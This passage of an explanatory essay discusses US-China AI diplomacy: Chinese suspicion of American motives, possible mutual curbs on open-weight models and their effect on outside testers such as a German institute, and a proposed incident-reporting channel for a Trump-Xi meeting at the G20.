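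But nothing they have agreed so far requires either of them to give anything up. Lee's question becomes much harder once cooperation means accepting a limit. A Chinese official would then ask whether the limit is there for safety or to preserve the American lead, and Trump has said he wants to preserve that lead. Chinese commentators are already suspicious of Washington's motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that, before the September talks, state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race, and predicted that further controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

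The rivalry may also make each country's models harder for outsiders to examine. Quartz (2026) reported that in July the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to their most capable ones. A tester in Bonn can download an open Chinese model and study it without permission. If Beijing closes the best ones, Germany's new institute and everyone else outside China will know less about them. But criminals would also find them harder to obtain, and criminal access is one of the dangers that oversight is supposed to address.

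Trump and Xi may meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they named an office at each end of the incident channel, or agreed on a short list of events that must go through it, the result would be modest but the first to include any practical detail. Merz could ask both presidents there whether they would extend the warnings to other countries.
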